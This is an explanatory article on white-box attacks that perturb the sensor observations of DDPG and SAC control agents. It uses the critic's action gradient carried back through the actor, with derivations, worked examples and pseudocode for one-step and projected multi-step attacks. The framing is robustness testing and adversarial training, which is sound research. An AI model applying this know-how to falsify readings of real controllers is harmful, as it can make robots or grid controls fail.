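# Observation attacks on actor-critic agents that follow the critic's value gradient through the actor

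## What are an actor, a critic and an observation attack?

An observation attack deliberately alters the data that an automatic controller receives from its sensors. The physical world stays the same, but the controller acts on false readings. The controllers discussed here are agents, programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Many agents that drive motors have an actor-critic design, in which one neural network (the actor) computes the action and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. An attacker who can read both networks can use the critic to find a small change to the readings that leads the actor to a harmful action. The technique developed from attacks on image classifiers in the mid-2010s.

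### A robot on two legs

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a common test problem, is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that moves in two dimensions. Every 0.008 seconds, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, and nine velocities. It responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the hips, knees and ankles. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. The penalty is 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques, or at most 0.006 per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, but ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

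A policy, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. Strictly, the observation differs from the state, which is the full condition of the environment. For the walker the two are nearly the same, since the observation leaves out only the distance already covered. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, assume that they are the same, and the letter s can stand for both until an attacker perturbs the observation. After that, s is the true observation and ŝ is the perturbed one.

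The agent's goal is a high discounted return, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take a walker that moves at a steady 3 metres per second and so earns about 4 per step. With γ = 0.99 its discounted return over a full episode is about 400. If it falls after 100 steps, the figure is about 254. Falling costs so much because it ends the stream of rewards, and an attacker who wants to do damage will usually want a fall.

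Two functions predict this return. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is the expected discounted return from s when the policy also picks the first action, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) for a deterministic policy. The difference matters to an attacker because Q takes the action as a separate input, while V takes only the state. With Q, one can hold the robot's posture fixed, change the torques, and see how the predicted return changes.

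### What DDPG, SAC and PPO learn

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced, trains a deterministic actor π(s) and a critic Q(s, a) side by side. It stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state (s, a, r, s′), and draws random batches of these records for training. For each record it computes a target,

y = r + γ·Q′(s′, π′(s′)),

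which is the reward that actually came plus the discounted forecast for what follows. Q′ and π′ are copies of the two networks whose weights trail slowly behind the originals, because training tends to diverge without them. The algorithm then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y. The result remains an estimate. When Lillicrap and colleagues compared it with the returns that their agents really earned, the critic was accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, though the agents still learned good policies there.

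The actor learns from the critic's slope. Write φ for the actor's weights. DDPG changes them in the direction

average over s of [ ∇ₐQ(s, a) at a = π(s) ] · ∇ᵩπ(s).

The first factor is the gradient of the critic with respect to the action. For the walker it has six entries, one per motor, and a positive entry for the left knee means that slightly more torque there would raise the critic's estimate of reward. The second factor is the gradient of the torques with respect to the actor's weights. By the chain rule, their product gives the change of weights that moves the torques in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014) supplied the theory behind this update by showing that the gradient of a deterministic policy's performance is the expected gradient of the action-value function, Q. The formula is still used, for example in *A Unified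 Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which applies it to an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines. A DDPG actor learns about reward only through the first factor, ∇ₐQ. The critic attack takes the same gradient, reverses its sign and carries it back to the actor's input instead of its weights.

SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps this channel and makes the actor stochastic. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the agent receives a bonus for randomness (entropy) on top of the task reward. The bonus encourages exploration and also counts toward Q, which estimates reward plus future bonuses. SAC trains two such critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. To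 train the actor, SAC writes the random action as a deterministic function of the state and a separate noise sample, so the gradient can pass back through Q and the action into the actor's weights, as in DDPG. Haarnoja and colleagues use the mean action for evaluation, and π(s) denotes that mean action for SAC.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works differently. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, pair a stochastic actor with a critic that learns only V(s). After each step one can compute

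r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is positive when things turned out better than the critic had forecast. PPO combines these surprises over several steps into an estimate of how good the action was, then makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. It also removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction (20 per cent in the best-scoring setting) in one round of updates. At no point does it differentiate the critic with respect to an action, and it could not, because the action is not among the critic's inputs. An attacker therefore finds a ready-made Q(s, a) in a DDPG or SAC agent. In a PPO agent there is usually only V(s), and the attacker has to train a Q-function separately or choose another method.

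Once training ends, none of the three algorithms needs its critic, because the actor alone turns observations into torques. In one of Haarnoja and colleagues' experiments, a small four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours while a workstation updated the networks and sent the latest policy to the robot's on-board computer to run. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gives the critic the simulator's full state during training. A real robot could never obtain that state, but the finished robot needs only the actor and its camera images. Someone who copies the software from a deployed robot may therefore get the actor but not the critic. The critic attack also requires access to the saved results of training.

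### Gradients with respect to the input

A neural network's output depends on its weights and on its input, and one can differentiate with respect to either. Training uses the first derivative. It holds the data fixed and moves the weights θ a little way down the slope of a loss, a number that measures the network's error:

θ ← θ − (learning rate) · ∇θ loss.

An attack uses the gradient with respect to the input. It holds the weights fixed and moves the input x, usually up the slope. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) call the gradient of an adversarial loss with respect to the input the most fundamental operation in attacks of this kind. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the training gradient, but the results differ in size. An actor for the walker with two hidden layers of 256 units,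 the size that Haarnoja and colleagues used for their robot, has about 72,000 weights, so its training gradient has about 72,000 numbers, while its input gradient has 17, one for each sensor reading.

An attacker with no limits could replace the readings altogether, which would show little about the agent. Researchers therefore set a budget, ε, on the size of the perturbation η = ŝ − s, and they measure size mainly in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single reading. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same ε allows very different perturbations under the two norms, so a budget means little unless the norm is stated. With ε = 0.1 in L∞, all 17 of the walker's readings may shift by 0.1 at once, which gives an L2 length of about 0.41. With ε = 0.1 in L2, the attacker may shift one reading by 0.1, or all 17 by about 0.024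 each.

The walker's observation mixes metres, radians and speeds, so a shift of 0.1 may be large for one entry and trivial for another. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) rescaled every state to lie between 0 and 1 before applying an L2 limit in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, an early study of attacks through the value function. The same ε on the same robot may therefore allow different attacks in two papers if only one rescales the states.

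The best-known attack of this family is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. It computes

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss),

where the loss measures how far the classifier is from the correct label. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss, and so the perturbation fills an L∞ budget completely. Each change is tiny, but an image has a great many pixels, and their effects on the output add up. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, although a person could not see the difference. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) the error rate of a simple classifier rose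 to 99.9 per cent.

Under an L2 budget, the steepest single step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient and ‖g‖₂ its length. Unlike the sign step, this step keeps the proportions of the gradient. Suppose g has two entries, 3 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. The sign step moves both readings by 0.1, while the L2 step moves the first by nearly 0.1 and the second by about 0.003. The L2 step also comes from work on images, and a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), lists it as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library, applies L∞ limits to agents with discrete actions and L2 limits to agents with continuous actions such as torques. FGM_QAC, the one-step critic attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), is an L2 attack.

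### What the attacker may do

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on a reinforcement-learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The critic attack targets only the observations, and it takes place after training, when the weights are fixed. The attacker is white-box, meaning it can read the weights of the actor and the critic and so compute gradients through both. At every step the attacker knows the true observation s and can give the actor any ŝ within the budget. It cannot push the robot, change the floor, override the motors or rewrite the networks.

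As the survey by Schott and colleagues points out, a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the action at that step. If an attacker reports that the walker's torso is leaning backwards when it is upright, but the actor outputs the same torques anyway, the attack has no effect. A shove, by contrast, moves the robot whatever the actor does. Pattanaik and colleagues accordingly count an attack as successful if it makes the agent more likely to take the "worst" action for the state it is really in, the one with the lowest Q. Classifiers have no direct counterpart to a worst action, because one wrong label usually counts the same as any other.

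Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put the arrangement into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process or SA-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and a discount factor γ. The SA-MDP adds a set B(s) for each state, which contains the observations that the adversary may substitute for s. With a budget, B(s) is the set of all ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε. The adversary is a function ν that picks one member, so that ν(s) = ŝ. Each step then runs as follows:

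1. The environment is in state s.
2. The actor receives ν(s), and the action is a = π(ν(s)), or a draw from π(· | ν(s)) if the policy is stochastic.
3. The next state follows from p(s′ | s, a), and the reward is R(s, a, s′).

The perturbed observation appears only in the second line. Zhang and colleagues contrast this setting with the older robust Markov decision process, in which the agent receives the true state but the environment may change adversarially, for instance through a change in the robot's mass. They also distinguish it from models of partial observation, which assign fixed probabilities to the possible readings, whereas ν can return the most damaging reading every time.

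For a fixed policy the worst adversary has a definite value. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ],

with a drawn from π(· | ŝ) and s′ from p(· | s, a). Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated application of this equation converges to the right answer, though that is practical only when the states are few enough to list. Their smallest example has three states. A policy that is optimal without an adversary earns nothing at all once the adversary misreports each state, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and goes on collecting some reward. They also prove that a single best policy against the strongest adversary need not exist, because protecting the agent in one state can mean giving up value in another.

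### Why researchers compute such attacks

Much of the interest in observation attacks comes from ordinary sensor error. A controller that copes with typical errors may still fail on an unlucky combination. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. If an engineer knows that each joint sensor on a walking robot is accurate to within ε, then an L∞ budget of ε covers every combination of errors the sensors can produce, and an attack searches that set for a harmful one. Random trials search it poorly because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, zero-mean noise has on average no component along any given direction, so its effects mostly cancel. An attack can instead use a gradient to find a damaging direction. If the attack makes the robot fall, it proves that a fatal error exists within the budget, but if it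 fails, a better attack might still succeed.

Deliberate falsification is a concern too, above all in industrial systems. For example, the survey by Schott and colleagues cites work on false sensor readings that destabilise the frequency control of power grids.

The other use is training, because an agent that is attacked while it learns may learn to withstand the attacks. Pattanaik and colleagues trained DDPG agents this way, hoping to make them robust to changes in mass and friction as well. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies the idea to a power grid. Its controller chooses from discrete actions and has no separate actor. From the thousandth training episode onwards, half of the episodes include gradient-based attacks on the voltage readings. Choosing how strong the attacks should be is harder than it is for classifiers, because errors accumulate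 along a trajectory. Schott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all its sensory information and recover, but on the bridge the same loss makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is no other way to the goal, the agent stops receiving the reward it was supposed to learn from.

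## How is the critic's gradient carried through the actor to the observation?

Among all the readings ŝ that the budget allows, the attacker looks for the one that leads the actor to the worst action for the robot's real situation. In symbols, it wants to

minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) over all ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε.

Because the actor and the critic are both neural networks, the attacker can differentiate Q(s, π(ŝ)) with respect to ŝ and change the readings in the direction that lowers Q. It cannot try every candidate, because even ten values for each of the walker's 17 readings give 10¹⁷ combinations, and the problem changes at every time step.

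Q(s, a) estimates the return if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy on true readings. An attacker who minimises it at every step therefore chooses each false reading as though it were the last. The worst adversary of the SA-MDP also accounts for the damage it can do later, so its equation contains Ṽ(s′) where an ordinary critic has V(s′). The survey by Schott and colleagues treats such an adversary as an agent whose environment includes the victim's policy, so finding its best behaviour is a second reinforcement-learning problem. The critic attack avoids that problem by using a value function already learned during the victim's training.

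### From torques back to sensor readings

Let the observation have n entries and the action m. If the attacker shifts the readings by a small vector δ, the actor's output changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the actor Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ, the rate at which torque i changes with reading j. A small change Δa in the action changes the critic's estimate by approximately ∇ₐQ · Δa. Putting Jδ in place of Δa gives

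Q(s, π(s + δ)) − Q(s, π(s)) ≈ ∇ₐQ · (Jδ) = (Jᵀ∇ₐQ) · δ.

The gradient of the attacker's objective at ŝ = s is therefore

g = Jᵀ∇ₐQ(s, a), with a = π(s).

| Quantity | Meaning | Shape | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇ₐQ | effect of each torque on the critic's estimate | m | 6 |
| J | effect of each reading on each torque | m × n | 6 × 17 |
| g = Jᵀ∇ₐQ | effect of each reading on the critic's estimate | n | 17 |

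For a single reading sⱼ, gⱼ is the sum over all motors of (∂Q/∂aᵢ)(∂πᵢ/∂sⱼ). For the walker's torso tilt, each of the six products is the change in a motor's torque per radian of reported tilt, multiplied by the change in Q per unit of that torque. These products can cancel, so a reading that strongly affects the torques can still have a small gⱼ. For example, if a larger reported tilt adds useful torque at the left knee and harmful torque at the right ankle, and their effects on Q nearly cancel, a false tilt changes the robot's movement a lot but barely changes its expected return.

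The gradient also shrinks when J or ∇ₐQ does. SAC actors usually pass their output through tanh to keep each torque between −1 and 1. When a torque is close to its limit, tanh is nearly flat, so small changes in the readings barely affect that torque, and its row of J is close to zero.

∇ₐQ shrinks for a different reason. DDPG and SAC train the actor to increase the critic's estimate, and near a peak of Q, small changes in the action have almost no effect on it. If a DDPG actor were perfectly trained and its best torques lay inside their limits, the attacker would have no gradient to follow at ŝ = s, even though a large enough change in torque would still do harm. In practice, training doesn't reach that point, and the attack uses the gradient that remains.

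*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares the calculation to DDPG's actor update, except that the attack optimises the observation instead of the policy parameters. Software that can train a DDPG actor therefore already contains nearly everything needed for the attack.

### FGM_QAC, step by step

FGM_QAC is the one-step version. Schott and colleagues define it as

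x′ = x − ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₓQ(stopgrad(x), μ(x)).

Here x is the true observation s, x′ is the perturbed observation ŝ, and μ(x) is the SAC actor's mean action. The observation enters the formula twice, once as the critic's own input and once through the actor. The stop-gradient treats the critic's own input as a constant during differentiation, without changing the value of Q. This removes the term for the critic's direct dependence on x, so g is exactly Jᵀ∇ₐQ. The minus sign moves the observation towards lower Q, and dividing by ‖g‖₂ gives the step a length of exactly ε.

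In pseudocode:

```
function critic_attack(s, ε):
    x ← copy of s, tracked for differentiation
    a ← μ(x)                    # forward through the actor
    q ← Q(s, a)                 # forward through the critic, s constant
    g ← gradient of q w.r.t. x  # backward: critic, then actor
    return s − ε · g / ‖g‖₂     # normalise and step
```

For the walker, the two forward passes turn 17 readings into six torques and then into one number, q. The backward pass starts from q and runs through the critic to its action inputs, which gives the six entries of ∇ₐQ, and then through the actor, which gives the 17 entries of g. The program never builds the matrix J, which would take one backward pass per motor. Instead, backpropagation computes the product Jᵀv for a given vector v in a single pass. The attack also doesn't need the gradients with respect to the weights, which a training step would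 compute as well.

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through each network, four in all. The agent then runs its actor again on ŝ, as it would have on s. Schott and colleagues attack a SAC agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that has 17 readings and six torques, as the walker does. The agent's actor and critic each have three hidden layers of 256 units, or about 138,000 weights per network. One pass takes roughly that many multiplications, so the four passes take about 550,000, which is trivial for any modern processor.

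If g is exactly zero, the last line of the formula divides by zero. Programmers commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent this, so the attack returns s unchanged.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, chosen so that every step fits on paper. The observation has two entries and the action has one:

π(s) = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂

Q(s, a) = s₁ + 3s₂ − (a − 0.5)².

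The true observation is s = (1, 1). The actor outputs a = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the critic's estimate is 1 + 3 − 0.09 = 3.91. The best action is 0.5, so this actor is good but not perfect.

The critic's slope with respect to the action is −2(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means that a higher action would raise the estimate. The actor Jacobian is the single row (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the two gives

g = 0.6 · (0.8, −0.6) = (0.48, −0.36), with ‖g‖₂ = 0.6.

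With an L2 budget of 0.1, the attack subtracts 0.1 · (0.8, −0.6) from s to get ŝ = (0.92, 1.06). On these false readings the actor outputs 0.736 − 0.636 = 0.1. The environment is still in the true state s, so the critic's estimate for that action is Q(s, 0.1) = 4 − 0.16 = 3.84, which is 0.07 lower than without the attack.

No other perturbation of that length lowers Q further in this example. Within an L2 budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the action anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and Q is lowest at 0.1. A sign error in the code would move the action to 0.3 and raise the Q estimate to 3.96, so the example is a useful test for an implementation. A perturbation of the same size along (0.6, 0.8) would leave the action at 0.2, because its effects on the actor's two terms cancel.

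With the same functions, at s = (1, 0.5) the actor outputs 0.5, the action at which Q peaks, so the critic's slope and g are both zero. Any change of action would lower Q, but the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. At s = (1, 0.49), the action is 0.506 and the slope is −0.012, a fiftieth of its magnitude in the main example. FGM_QAC still takes a full step of 0.1 because normalisation discards the gradient's size and keeps only its direction.

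### L2 step or sign step

A sign step of 0.1 from s = (1, 1) moves each reading by 0.1, to ŝ = (0.9, 1.1). The action falls to 0.06 and Q(s, a) to about 3.806, lower than the 3.84 from the L2 step. But the sign step has an L2 length of 0.141, so the two attacks did not have the same budget. An L2 step of 0.141 would lower Q(s, a) to about 3.805, slightly below the sign step's result.

To first order, the best L2 step lowers Q by ε‖g‖₂, and the best L∞ step lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. In the example, the predicted drops are 0.06 and 0.084, but the actual drops are 0.07 and about 0.104, because this critic's value falls more steeply as the action moves further from the value's peak.

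The choice of norm matters when comparing published budgets. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) attacks SAC agents with ε = 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2D and 0.15 on Ant. It takes these scales from earlier studies such as that of Zhang and colleagues, who use the L∞ norm. Schott and colleagues test HalfCheetah at L2 budgets up to 0.2. Because HalfCheetah has 17 readings, an L∞ budget of 0.15 allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to about 0.62, roughly three times the largest that Schott and colleagues allow. The two studies may also measure the readings in different units.

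Schott and colleagues also use L2 normalisation to separate an attack's direction from its magnitude. They take a direction of length 1 from FGM_QAC and let a separately trained network choose the magnitude for each state. A sign step would work just as easily in this scheme, but the magnitude would then be the amount by which each reading shifts.

### Readings in different units

The direction of an L2 step depends on the relative sizes of the entries of g, and therefore on the units of the readings. If an engineer records a joint angle in degrees instead of radians, each unit stands for a smaller movement, so the angle's entry in g shrinks by a factor of about 57. The attack then puts less of its budget into that joint, although the robot has not changed.

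The usual remedy is to rescale the readings first. Zhang and colleagues measure each reading's standard deviation while an ordinary DDPG agent runs without an attacker, divide the reading by it, and apply the budget to the result. On Walker2D, their ε of 0.05 lets each reading move by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation. Pattanaik and colleagues instead scale readings to between 0 and 1, so the budget depends on the minimum and maximum values a sensor can report.

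An L2 step on the rescaled readings changes reading j, in its original units, by an amount proportional to σⱼ²gⱼ, where σⱼ is the reading's standard deviation. Rescaling therefore changes the attack's direction as well as its size, and most of the perturbation goes to readings that vary a lot. In the worked example, let s₁ have a standard deviation of 1 and s₂ one of 0.1. The unscaled attack moves the readings by −0.08 and +0.06, which for s₂ is more than half a standard deviation. The rescaled attack moves them by about −0.0997 and +0.0007, and the action drops to 0.12, compared with 0.1 under the unscaled attack.

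A sign step is less sensitive to rescaling, which changes the size of each reading's move to εσⱼ but not its direction. Neither way of scaling is right in itself. If the perturbation represents sensor error, the natural unit for each reading is its sensor's accuracy, which may have little to do with how much the reading varies as the robot walks.

### One step or several

The gradient at s gives the slope only at s, and the slope can change within a distance ε. Many actors and critics, including those of Schott and colleagues, use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The hidden layers of such a network are linear within small regions, and their slope changes abruptly at the boundaries. A perturbation may cross several boundaries, and the J computed at s is no longer accurate after the first.

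The K-step version recomputes the gradient along the way. Zhang and colleagues write it, in the notation used here, as

ŝₖ₊₁ = ŝₖ − β · proj[ ∇Q(s, π(ŝₖ)) ], for k = 0, …, K − 1,

starting from ŝ₀ = s, with step size β and with the gradient taken with respect to ŝₖ. The critic's own input stays at s throughout, while the actor's input moves. The operation proj keeps the result within the budget. For an L∞ budget Zhang and colleagues use the sign of the gradient for it, and in their attack on agents with discrete actions they typically set the step size to ε/K. K such steps can never add up to more than ε in any reading. The attack also clips each reading to the range that the sensor can produce.

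Liu and colleagues project the readings instead of the gradient. They take an ordinary gradient step and, if it exceeds the budget, return to the nearest permitted point. Their steps can be longer than ε/K, so the search can reach the edge of the budget early and then move along it to a worse point. They stop once the critic's estimate and the perturbation both barely change.

In the worked example extra steps would gain nothing, because a linear actor with a single action always yields the same direction. A second illustration shows the difference. Let the observation and the action both have two entries, with π(s) = s and Q(s, a) = −a₁² − 10a₂², and let s = (0.1, 0.02). The estimate starts at −0.014. Under an L2 budget of 0.1 the attacks end as follows:

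| Attack | Q(s, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|
| One step of 0.1 | −0.141 |
| Two steps of 0.05, gradient recomputed | −0.147 |
| Repeated steps with projection, until nothing changes | −0.155 |

At the start, the slope for a₂ is only twice the slope for a₁. As a₂ grows, its slope rises quickly and the best direction turns towards a₂. The single step keeps the starting direction throughout. The two half-steps correct the direction midway, but because they don't form a straight line, they end slightly inside the budget, and projection makes up the difference.

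Each additional step takes another four passes, so ten steps take 40, compared with four for FGM_QAC. Liu and colleagues' search converges after a few iterations and takes less than 10 milliseconds. The walker acts every 8 milliseconds. A simulator pauses while the attack is computed, but on a physical robot an attack that takes this long could come too late to disrupt the action it targets.

Pattanaik and colleagues use a method between the two. They compute one normalised direction, try many random distances along it, and keep the reading whose action has the lowest Q in the true state. Their direction includes the extra term that the stop-gradient removes. The random distances protect against overshooting, since the lowest value may lie well short of the full budget. On two simple tasks with discrete actions, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, this search lowered the reward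 more than the same number of gradient-descent steps did. More gradient evaluations therefore need not make a stronger attack. Those agents had no separate actor and the attack used a different loss, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would rank against a DDPG or SAC agent.

The projected version is still in use. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* runs it against SAC agents under the name PGD (minQ), where PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

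### The mean action or a random one

Against a SAC actor, the attacker can use the mean action or randomly sampled actions. FGM_QAC uses the mean, which suits an agent that also takes the mean action after training. If the agent keeps sampling its actions, the attacker should target the average of Q(s, a) over those samples, which is how Liu and colleagues define their objective. Their practical algorithm, however, evaluates the critic at π(ŝ) without explicitly averaging.

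How much this matters depends on the shape of the critic. Suppose the actor in the first example drew its action from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of Q would then be

s₁ + 3s₂ − (μ − 0.5)² − σ².

If σ is the same for every observation, the last term is a constant, and both objectives have the same gradient. In SAC, the actor also computes σ from the observation, so an attacker who averages over actions, unlike one who uses only the mean, can look for observations that make the agent more erratic.

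To average over sampled actions, the attacker writes each action as μ(ŝ) + σ(ŝ) · noise, as SAC does in training, and backpropagates through both terms. One draw gives a noisy gradient, and each additional draw needs its own forward and backward pass through the critic. The mean action gives the same gradient every time for the same observation, which also makes experiments easier to repeat.

### Which critic to descend

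The definition of FGM_QAC uses a single Q, but SAC has two critics, and Schott and colleagues do not specify which one Q refers to. An attacker could use either critic, their average, or their minimum.

The minimum of the two critics' estimates matches the quantity that the SAC actor learned to increase. Its gradient at any point is the gradient of whichever critic is lower there, so the direction can jump when the order changes. If one critic wrongly assigns a very low value to a harmless action, the minimum takes that value, and the attack uses its perturbation budget to lead the agent to that action. Descending the larger of the two estimates guards against this, because an action then counts as bad only if both critics rate it low. Descending the average is a compromise between the two. All three options require a forward pass through both critics, which adds little computation.

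Zhang and colleagues trained a new Q-function for an agent they wanted to attack. They note that two Q-networks can make this training more stable, but that one was enough in most settings because the agent's policy was fixed.

The critic can estimate something other than reward. Liu and colleagues study agents that must keep a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. They train one critic for the reward and another for the cost. Their agents learn with a variant of PPO, which doesn't use a Q-function, so both critics are trained only for the attacks. One attack raises the cost critic's estimate by the same route through the actor, and the other raises the reward critic's estimate. They prove that any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy must break the limit, so an attack that pushes the reward above that level makes the agent unsafe, and a supervisor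 who watches only the reward would not notice.

Both of these attacks raise the critic's estimate, whereas FGM_QAC lowers it. Liu and colleagues print the update with a minus sign in front of the gradient, which would lower the estimate, so anyone implementing the formula has to change the minus to a plus.

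## Why must the critic keep the true observation when the gradient is taken?

In Q(s, π(s)) the observation is an input to both networks, but an observation attacker controls only what the actor receives. If the attacker differentiates through both inputs, the gradient mixes the effect of a false reading with the effect of being in a different state. A step along that gradient can leave the agent better off than before the attack.

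### Two routes from a reading to the critic

Suppose the program adds a small vector δ to the observation and passes the result to both networks. The critic's estimate then changes by approximately

(∂Q/∂s) · δ + ∇ₐQ · (Jδ),

which makes the full gradient

∂Q/∂s + Jᵀ∇ₐQ.

The state term, ∂Q/∂s, is the critic's slope with the action held fixed. It measures how the expected return would change if the robot were in a slightly different state and applied the same torques. The action term, Jᵀ∇ₐQ, is the gradient g that FGM_QAC uses, and it measures the change in expected return caused by changes in the torques. Because an observation attack does not change the robot's true state, only the action term measures an effect the attacker can cause.

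The walker earns reward for forward speed, so its expected return is usually lower when it is slow, and an attacker who follows the state term will report a lower speed. But the false reading does not itself slow the walker; it can only change the action the actor chooses. The actor might push harder with the legs, which could trip the walker, make no difference, or make it run faster. The state term contains no information about which of these will happen.

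The same point holds for any critic. If we add to Q(s, a) a function f(s) that depends only on the state, the value of every action in s changes by the same amount. The worst action, the attacker's best perturbation and the action term therefore stay the same. The full gradient, however, gains the gradient of f, which can point in any direction.

Good training makes the problem worse. It shrinks ∇ₐQ but not ∂Q/∂s, because some states are better than others, so the state term dominates the sum more as the actor improves. When the actor's action is at a peak of Q inside the torque limits, ∇ₐQ is zero and the full gradient is just the state term.

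### The worked example with the wrong gradient

In the earlier example, π(s) = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂, Q(s, a) = s₁ + 3s₂ − (a − 0.5)², and s = (1, 1). The state term is (1, 3) and the action term is (0.48, −0.36), so the full gradient is (1.48, 2.64), with a length of about 3.03. An L2 step of 0.1 against this gradient gives ŝ ≈ (0.951, 0.913).

On these readings the actor's output rises from 0.2 to about 0.213, which is closer to the best action, 0.5. Q(s, a) rises from 3.91 to about 3.918, so the attack helps the agent. Meanwhile Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the critic's estimate if it also receives the false readings, falls to about 3.607. A programmer who logs this estimate instead of Q(s, π(ŝ)) will wrongly believe that the attack works very well.

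The figure of 3.607 would be right if the environment itself moved to (0.951, 0.913) and the agent saw the new state. The two directions compare as follows:

| Step of length 0.1 | Only the reading changes: Q(s, π(ŝ)) | The true state changes too: Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.910 | 3.910 |
| Against the action term | 3.840 | 3.940 |
| Against the full gradient | 3.918 | 3.607 |

Someone who can really move the environment should use the full gradient, and would help the agent by using the action term.

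The reversal happens here because the state term points partly against the action term and is about five times as long. If the two were at right angles, the state term would only waste budget, and with these lengths the attack would keep about 19 per cent of its first-order effect. The walker has 17 readings, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are usually close to right angles. With the same lengths as in the example and unrelated directions, the attack would lose most of its strength in a typical state and would help the agent in slightly more than a fifth of states. Real networks may not follow this pattern, because both terms come from the same critic and their directions may be related.

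Including the state term weakens a sign step less in the example. Both entries of the full gradient are positive, so the step gives ŝ = (0.9, 0.9) and an action of 0.18. Q(s, a) falls by 0.012 to about 3.898, compared with a drop of 0.104 for the sign step along the action term. The state term reverses the sign for s₂ but not for s₁, so the change in s₁ still moves the action in the harmful direction.

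The mistake can also help the attack. At s = (1, 0.5), FGM_QAC has no direction to follow, but the full gradient is still (1, 3). A step of 0.1 against it moves the action from its best value, 0.5, to about 0.532 and lowers Q(s, a) by 0.001, a tenth of the largest drop this budget allows. Any other direction that changed the action would also have lowered Q(s, a), so the state term is no better here than a random guess.

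### The DDPG attack of 2017

Pattanaik and colleagues used the full gradient in their attack on DDPG, and Pattanaik and colleagues repeated the formula in a conference abstract in 2018. In the notation used here, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the action π(s) and its value Q(s, π(s)), with DDPG's slowly trailing copy of the critic. Store the value as the one to beat.
2. Differentiate Q with respect to the observation through both inputs, and divide the result by its length to get a direction u.
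3. Draw a random distance n between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, and form the candidate ŝ = s − n·u.
4. Compute π(ŝ) and its value in the true state, Q(s, π(ŝ)).
5. If this value is lower than the stored one, store it and keep the candidate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the last candidate kept.

Step 4 correctly gives s to the critic and ŝ to the actor. Only the direction in step 2 is wrong. Step 5 partly protects against that error because it never accepts a candidate that the critic rates as better for the agent.

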